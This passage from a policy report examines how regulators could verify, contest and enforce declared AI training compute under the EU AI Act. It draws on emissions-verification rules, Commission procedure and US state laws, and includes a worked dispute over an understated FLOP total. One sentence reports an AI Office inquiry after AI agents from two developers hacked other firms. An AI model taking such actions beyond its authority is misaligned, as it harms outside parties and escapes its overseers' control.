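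- It could look at the pattern across runs. Honest values of r should scatter on both sides of the average. If one developer's values are always just below the flagging line, that is suspicious even though no single run exceeds it.

A regulator should make clear that the margin determines when it starts an inquiry, not how much undeclared training it permits. If a whistleblower reveals 5% undeclared training, the developer should not be able to cite an 18% margin as a defense.

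### The materiality levels for emissions reports

The European Union has long checked reported quantities in its emissions trading system, under which power stations, factories and airlines report their greenhouse gas emissions and surrender an allowance for each tonne. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2067* (2018) requires an independent, accredited verifier to check each report. The verifier aims for "reasonable assurance" (defined as high but not absolute) that the report contains no *material misstatement*. The materiality level is 5% of reported emissions for most installations and 2% for those that emit more than 500,000 tonnes a year.

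These levels are far stricter than the 30% for training compute. If the 5% level applied to the example run, leaving out attention would be a material misstatement. But the 5% and the 30% are not quite comparable, because the definition of a misstatement excludes permitted measurement uncertainty, which the emissions system limits separately. For installations that can't use the standard methods, the monitoring rules on EUR-Lex (2024) cap this uncertainty at 7.5%, 5% or 2.5% of annual emissions, with the lowest limit for the largest emitters. *The Monitoring and Reporting Regulation* (2021), a Commission guidance document, explains how to assess the uncertainty.

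Regulators of training compute could copy this distinction. An operator has to correct any misstatement the verifier reports, even one below the 5% level, but some measurement uncertainty is acceptable because nobody can remove it. A developer that leaves attention out of its declared FLOP should likewise correct the figure, however small the error, and the margin should cover only what the developer cannot correct.

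Under the emissions rules, a misstatement is material if it could affect how the authority treats the report. A verifier may treat even an error below the percentage level as material because of its size, nature or circumstances. By that standard, an omission of 1% would be material if it kept a model below 10^25 FLOP.

Two of the monitoring rules address problems that also arise with chip logs. When one installation sends carbon dioxide to another and both measure it, they report the average of their measurements if measurement uncertainty can explain the difference. Otherwise, they must make a conservative adjustment that the authority approves. When readings of gas concentration are missing, the operator fills the gap with the average plus two standard deviations, so it has no reason to discard unfavorable data. If a developer lost a week of utilization readings from a run that averaged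 53% with a standard deviation of 3 points, the equivalent rule would assume 59% for that week.

The analogy with emissions also fails because a compute threshold is all or nothing. An emitter pays for each tonne, so a 5% error changes its bill by about 5%. The same error in a FLOP count may put a training run on the wrong side of the threshold, or it may make no difference. A materiality level based on a percentage of the total therefore suits emissions charges much better than compute thresholds.

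Emissions are also easier to define than training compute. An installation has to include emissions from start-ups, shutdowns and emergencies, and nobody has to decide whether a given tonne of carbon dioxide contributed to the finished product. The Commission's rules for training compute require that kind of judgement about recomputation, experiments and failed branches. A verifier could therefore read the counters perfectly and still disagree with the developer by 10% about what to include in the total.

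Emissions verifiers also have better data than compute verifiers. They can check fuel invoices from independent suppliers, and operators have to calibrate their meters and assess the measurement uncertainty. No chip on sale has a FLOP meter calibrated to a legal standard. Installations report every year, so verifiers can compare new figures with earlier ones, but a developer may train a model of a given design only once.

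A regulator could start with a provisional margin and tighten it as evidence accumulates. The EU has done something similar with its carbon border charge, which applies to the emissions from making certain imported goods. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2546* (2025) sets a materiality level of 5% for each tonne of goods from January 2026. This level balances accuracy against the novelty and complexity of the task, and it can be revised with experience. For training compute, the most useful evidence would be a set of runs by cooperative developers, with independent readings and complete records, from which a regulator could measure how much r varies when declarations are honest.

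## Deciding disputes over reported compute

When a discrepancy exceeds the tolerance margin, the regulator asks the developer to explain it, but the two may still disagree. As of early December 2026, no regulator or court has publicly decided a dispute over how much compute a model's training used. The European Union has a procedure that could lead to such a decision. American laws mostly leave the question to the ordinary courts.

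### Facts, method and law

The example run's developer attributes 250,000 chip-hours to redone steps. The regulator might doubt that the failures happened, which is a dispute over facts. It might accept the failures but disagree about the utilization to apply to those hours, which is a dispute over method. Or it might accept the developer's figure of 3.6×10^23 FLOP but argue that the law still counts repeated work.

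| Dispute | Typical question | Evidence | Best placed to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | How many chip-hours or tokens did the run use? | Cloud bills, job lists, saved checkpoints | Auditors or the regulator's investigators |
| Method | Which utilization applies to which hours? | Counter readings, profiler tests | Engineers independent of both sides |
| Law | Does an abandoned branch count? | The statute and official guidance | The regulator first, then a court |

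An auditor can compare a bill with a log without knowing how the model works. An engineer can profile a few training steps to measure how much the software recomputes. But neither has the authority to decide what "cumulative" means in the AI Act.

It saves effort to calculate the total under every plausible reading of the law before arguing about which is right. If all the totals fall on the same side of the threshold, nobody has to settle the legal question.

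FIZ Karlsruhe, a German research-information institute, doubted that authorities could handle such disputes. Its *GPAI Consultation*, a response to the Commission's draft guidelines, argued that FLOP totals are costly for regulators and courts to determine, which would weaken enforcement. The objection is strongest for disputes over method, where a judge would depend heavily on experts, and weaker for disputes over chip-hours, where courts could use invoices, which they handle routinely.

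### Notifying the Commission and contesting the classification

The European procedure begins when a provider notifies the Commission that its model meets the threshold. According to the European Commission's online copy of *Article 52*, the provider may argue in the notification that the model is an exception and presents no systemic risk.

A provider making this argument accepts that the model met the threshold and disputes only its risk. Article 52 contains no separate procedure for disputing the FLOP count itself, and a provider that disputes the count simply doesn't notify.

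A provider that is unsure could notify anyway and contest the classification. The European Commission accepts arguments based on the model's capabilities, including benchmark results, and considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold. A provider would therefore have an easier case for a model at 1.04×10^25 FLOP than for one at 10^26. The Commission does not accept the argument that the provider's own safeguards have made the model safe. If it plans to reject the provider's case, it sends the provider a draft decision to respond to.

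### What the Commission can demand to see

The European Commission calls technical dialogues with providers "a first tool of choice" in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, an answer on its help site. If this informal contact is not enough, the Commission may use its formal powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes these as three powers that escalate in sequence, starting with requests for information.

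*Article 91* lets the Commission ask for the documentation a provider must keep and for "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance. That wording seems broad enough to cover counter readings, the scheduler's job list and checkpoint history. The power applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, so the example run's developer can't refuse on the ground that its model is below 10^25 FLOP.

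The Commission can send Article 91 requests to a model's provider, but not to the provider's cloud company. The provider can pass on its cloud bills, but the Commission would want the cloud company to confirm them, and Article 91 doesn't oblige the cloud company to do so. The same gap affects purchased training data. Even if the seller is also a model provider, Article 91 only lets the Commission ask about the seller's own compliance, not its customers'.

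If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model after consulting a board of member states' representatives. The Commission can then request access to the model through "appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It is unclear whether this access includes the training logs.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) provides that access may include the model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state. The list does not mention training records, and the infrastructure that hosts a model may not be the cluster that trained it.

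The right of access seems not to cover training logs, because the regulation describes access to the model and its elements, and a record of how long the chips ran is not part of a model. Article 91 is therefore the safer route to the logs. The best argument for a wider reading is that access may extend to everything the provider's employees can reach, and some employees can open the logs. An evaluation may also be carried out to assess compliance, which could depend on those logs.

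Access to the model would settle part of a dispute. Evaluators could use the weights and source code to confirm how many parameters the model has, how many are active for each token and how much arithmetic attention requires. If the source code included the training software, they could also check whether the chips repeated the forward pass. They could then calculate the FLOP per token, but they would still need the number of tokens. A developer could train on 15 trillion tokens, declare 10 trillion and provide the real model.

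The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. The implementing regulation requires it to consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any provider, and whether the expert has had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to an appointment, and the Commission can end one if it doubts the expert's independence. Most people who have measured utilization on thousands of chips work for AI developers, chip makers or cloud companies, so suitable experts may be hard to find.

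### Measures, fines and review by the courts

The Commission can next request measures under Article 93. It may ask a provider to comply with Article 53, for example by correcting the compute figure in its technical documentation, but the clause that allows this does not cover the systemic risk duties in Article 55. The Commission can request measures to reduce risk only if an evaluation has raised serious concern about a systemic risk. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model where "necessary and appropriate", but a compute total 4% over the threshold would hardly justify a recall by itself.

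Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It must first find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, which protects a developer that took a reasonable position on an unclear rule.

The Commission can also fine a provider for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, and it can prove the violation without settling the FLOP total. If the example run's developer says it trained on 10 trillion tokens but its own records show 10.5 trillion, its answer is false, even though 6ND with the higher count would still put the model below the threshold.

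The implementing regulation sets out the procedure for cases that may end in a fine. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

- **Preliminary findings.** The Commission sends its provisional conclusions to the provider, which has at least 21 days to answer in writing. The answer may run to 50 pages, but supporting evidence can go in annexes outside the limit. This suits a compute dispute, since a reconciliation statement and its records are evidence.
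- **Access to the file.** The provider can see the Commission's evidence once it has the preliminary findings, but not before.
- **Closing and reopening.** The Commission closes the case if it finds no grounds for a fine. It can reopen the case if it relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, for instance a false account of an abandoned branch.
- **Time limits.** The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. If the conduct continues, the five years start when it stops. Each request for information or invitation to a formal dialogue restarts the clock, up to a total of ten years, not counting time in court. A failure to notify arguably continues until the provider notifies, so the clock might not start for a long time.

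Other procedural rights come from general product law. *Article 94*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives model providers the rights in *Article 18* (2019) of the EU's market surveillance regulation. Before making a decision, the Commission must give the provider an opportunity to be heard. It must then state the exact grounds for the decision and tell the provider what remedies are available.

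The Court of Justice can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* confirms. A company normally has two months to bring a challenge, starting in the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts. The judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. They can annul other decisions but not replace them with their own. They generally check the Commission's facts and its reading of the law closely, but defer to it more on complex technical assessments. A developer would therefore probably find it easier to overturn the Commission's view on whether a branch counts than its choice of utilization figure.

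### The first information requests

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the document was titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their Article 55 duties.

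Public accounts of the requests do not mention training compute. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the questions covered the security of models and their physical infrastructure, access for outside evaluators, and monitoring after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Virkkunen did not name the developers that received the security questions, but Mondaq's *AI Round Up August 2026* (2026) reported that they were OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

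The AI Office was later investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other firms, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The article also reported that lawyers disputed how far the Act reached. In November the Commission asked both companies for more details about the incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

The same newsletter summarizes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify these declarations, including those about compute use.

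### Designating a model without settling its FLOP

Under Article 52(4), the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk using the criteria in Annex XIII to the Act, so it does not always need to resolve a dispute over compute. The Commission's examples of these criteria include the model's evaluated capabilities, number of users, scalability and access to tools. The annex also lists compute, which the Commission may infer from the estimated cost, duration or energy use of training. If the example model performed as well as models far above the threshold, the Commission could designate it whether its total was 9.5×10^24 or 1.04×10^25 FLOP.

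Designation avoids a long technical dispute, but the systemic risk duties then begin only when the Commission informs the provider. To penalize earlier conduct, the Commission still has to prove the FLOP total. If it establishes that the model met the threshold and the provider failed to notify it, the duties date from when the model met the threshold, and the provider may face a fine for the earlier breach.

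The Commission also has to show that the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. That may be harder than counting operations if the model is mediocre despite using a lot of compute, though designation also matters least for such a model.

A provider can ask the Commission to reassess an Annex XIII designation after six months. The provider has to give reasons that have arisen since the decision, so a complaint that the Commission originally miscounted the FLOP would probably have to go to court.

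### The model's status during a dispute

Disputes take time, and developers release new models every few months. A rule that suspended the duties until a case ended would give every provider near the threshold a reason to start one. European law mostly avoids creating this incentive.

| Situation | Do the systemic risk duties apply in the meantime? |
|---|---|
| The provider notifies and contests the classification | Yes, until it learns that the Commission has accepted its arguments |
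| The provider does not notify because it believes the model is below the threshold | Yes, if the model did meet the threshold, though this may become clear only later |
| The Commission considers an Annex XIII designation | No, unless the model also met the threshold |
| The provider challenges a designation in court | Yes, unless the court suspends the decision |

Under the second row, an honest developer may discover years later that it has been in breach. It can reduce this danger by notifying as a precaution, or by carrying out the risk assessments voluntarily while it disputes the count.

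The Commission can also order interim measures before it opens a case, which may include keeping a model off the market. It can do this only when there is both initial evidence of an infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the Act protects. A gap between two FLOP figures would not meet that test without evidence that the model was dangerous.

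### Who has to prove what

The Commission's guidelines place the burden of proof on a provider that wants to rebut the presumption of high-impact capabilities, but they do not establish who has to prove that the model exceeded 10^25 FLOP. Under general EU law, an authority that imposes a fine has to prove the infringement, and the company gets the benefit of any doubt. The burden would therefore start with the Commission.

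This would make close cases almost impossible to prove if it were applied strictly. The example run's chips executed 1.44×10^25 FLOP with full recomputation and texts of 8,192 tokens. The Commission could establish that total from the counters, but it would struggle to disprove the developer's account of what each operation was for.

A sensible solution is for the Commission to prove how many operations the chips executed and for the developer to prove each deduction. The developer has the records and benefits from the deductions, so it should have to support them. The next table shows how much each deduction matters. The totals include attention, which the developer left out of its original figure of 9.0×10^24 FLOP.

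| Deduction the developer fails to prove | Resulting total |
|---|---|
| None | 9.5×10^24 |
| Redone steps | 9.9×10^24 |
| Abandoned branch | 1.04×10^25 |
| Recomputation | 1.31×10^25 |

Counting an item in full whenever its log is missing could be harsh on an honest developer, so the regulator should accept other evidence, such as a profiler test to support a deduction for recomputation, or storage traffic to support one for redone steps. The reason for abandoning a branch is harder to reconstruct, because it may survive only in test results and messages between engineers. The item should count in full only if the developer has no credible evidence for the deduction.

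Neither Article 91 nor the implementing regulation sets a period for keeping raw chip records. The Commission has at least five years to act, and sometimes ten, so a retention rule should cover at least five years. Storage would cost very little, because NVIDIA's two counter readings per chip every 30 seconds would come to about 1.9 billion numbers for the whole example run, or 7.5 gigabytes at four bytes each.

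If a developer destroyed records after receiving a request for them, the regulator could reasonably assume that the records would have hurt the developer's case. That assumption would be unfair if the developer had deleted them on a normal schedule before anyone asked.

### Trade secrets

A developer that has to prove its deductions will reveal a good deal about its model, including its design, the amount of data and which experiments failed. The Commission must keep business secrets confidential, but it must also let a provider see the evidence against it, some of which may belong to other companies.

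The implementing regulation handles this with two levels of access. The provider receives every document mentioned in the preliminary findings, with business secrets redacted. Its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the whole file unredacted, except for the Commission's internal papers and, exceptionally, documents whose disclosure would do too much harm. The provider must name these people in advance, and they can't be its employees or pass on what they read.

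Suppose the developer bought training text from another company, which voluntarily told the Commission how much compute it had used to generate the text. That figure would reveal the approximate size of the seller's model. The developer's outside experts could check the calculation, but its own engineers would see only the redacted version and would have to defend a FLOP total without knowing one of the numbers in it.

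Partial disclosure is awkward but better than the alternatives, because full disclosure would discourage sellers and cloud companies from helping, and complete secrecy would prevent the developer from finding a mistake.

### American enforcement

California's SB 53 has no procedure for contesting a FLOP total because it doesn't require anyone to report one. Only the state's attorney general can sue for civil penalties, which apply to large frontier developers and can reach $1 million per violation. If a developer denied that it had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, the attorney general would have to prove otherwise to show that the law applied.

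The court would then decide the facts, the method and the law in a single case, with expert witnesses on each side. The attorney general could subpoena records from the developer and its cloud company, which is an advantage over Article 91. Judges can protect trade secrets by limiting who sees the documents. But the court would have to decide how to treat abandoned branches or synthetic data with almost no guidance from the statute.

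A false compute figure might not by itself violate SB 53. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about how a developer manages it, and a FLOP total is only loosely connected to either. European law is clearer because it penalizes any misleading answer to a formal request.

New York's attorney general would also enforce the RAISE Act. Under the terms Governor Hochul announced in December 2025, penalties would be up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the state's Department of Financial Services would include a new oversight office. That office could develop technical expertise that a court lacks, but a judge would still make the final decision in a lawsuit.

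The reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 never took effect, so it offers no procedure for challenging a reported total. If a future rule required developers to report FLOP to a federal agency, the existing law against knowingly false statements to the government would cover a falsified token count, but not an honest disagreement about utilization.

### Disputes between countries

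A treaty on AI training would face the same three kinds of dispute, but there would be no court that every party already accepts. The verification proposals described earlier deal mainly with how inspectors would gather evidence. The open letter to EU leaders asks them to support an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada has proposed, but a board that discusses risks might not have the power to rule on a country's FLOP count.

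Nuclear safeguards offer a working model for deciding these disputes. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) examine a country's records and materials, and the agency's Board of Governors draws the conclusions. Under the standard agreement, most disputes over interpretation can go to a panel of three arbitrators, but the country can't use arbitration to delay the consequences of the Board's findings on whether it has diverted material.

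The burden of proof also differs, because the Board can act if the agency is "not able to verify" that no material has gone to weapons, without proving that any did. Applied to compute, this standard would allow an adverse finding against the operator in Scher and Thiergart's example, which declared 10^25 FLOP while its chips performed 1.5×10^25, unless the operator could explain the difference. That may be reasonable for a treaty meant to prevent a catastrophe, but it would be too severe for a fine under the AI Act, since an honest developer with poor records would look the same as a dishonest one.

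### The example run in a European dispute

Suppose the example run's developer used full recomputation and texts of 8,192 tokens. It has documented 9.0×10^24 FLOP and has not notified the Commission. An employee claims through the AI Office's whistleblower tool that the abandoned branch was a serious candidate for release. The case might then proceed as follows. "Law" marks a step that existing rules provide for, "guidance" marks a step that depends on the Commission's non-binding guidelines, and "proposal" marks a step that no rule requires.

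1. **Law.** The AI Office discusses the claim with the developer, then sends an Article 91 request for its compute records.
2. **Proposal.** The request asks for a reconciliation statement, with the chips' counter readings attached. Article 91 lets the Commission ask for the information but prescribes no format.
3. **Law.** The developer answers that its chips executed 1.44×10^25 FLOP and lists its deductions. It describes the branch as a failed experiment, caused by a learning rate that was too high. If this is misleading, the developer risks a fine.
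4. **Proposal.** The cloud company confirms the 7.8 million chip-hours at the developer's request. An engineer whom both sides accept profiles a short stretch of training, confirms the deduction for recomputation, and finds that attention adds 5.6% to the declared figure. The developer corrects it to 9.5×10^24.
5. **Proposal.** The two sides calculate the total under each reading of the law. Counting the redone steps alone gives 9.9×10^24, still below the threshold, so they set that question aside. Counting the branch gives 1.04×10^25.
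6. **Law.** The Commission sends a second request, for test results and internal messages about the branch. They show that the developer trained the branch on a different data mixture and compared it with the main version before choosing which to release. The learning rate was normal.
7. **Guidance.** The Commission has to decide whether a losing candidate counts. It decides that the branch resembles rejected samples of synthetic data, which its guidelines count.
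8. **Law.** After hearing the developer, the Commission designates the model as one that met the threshold without a notification. If the branch had finished by then, the total passed 10^25 FLOP about 55 hours of productive training before the end of the run, and the systemic risk duties date from that moment.
9. **Law.** The Commission opens a case for a fine and sends preliminary findings. The developer has at least 21 days to respond. It has a good defence to the charge of failing to notify, because the guidelines didn't mention abandoned branches and leaving this one out was a defensible reading. It has a much weaker defence for its false account of the branch.
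10. **Law.** The developer challenges the designation and the fine in the General Court. The designation stays in force unless the court suspends it.

If the court decides that the branch doesn't count, the total returns to 9.5×10^24 FLOP and the designation no longer applies. A fine for the misleading answer could still stand, because the developer's explanation was false under either reading of the law.

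If the model's capabilities matched those of the most advanced models, the Commission could have shortened the process after step 5 by designating the model under Annex XIII and leaving the branch out of the decision. But the duties would then have applied only from the date of designation, and the next developer with an abandoned branch would have had no ruling to follow.
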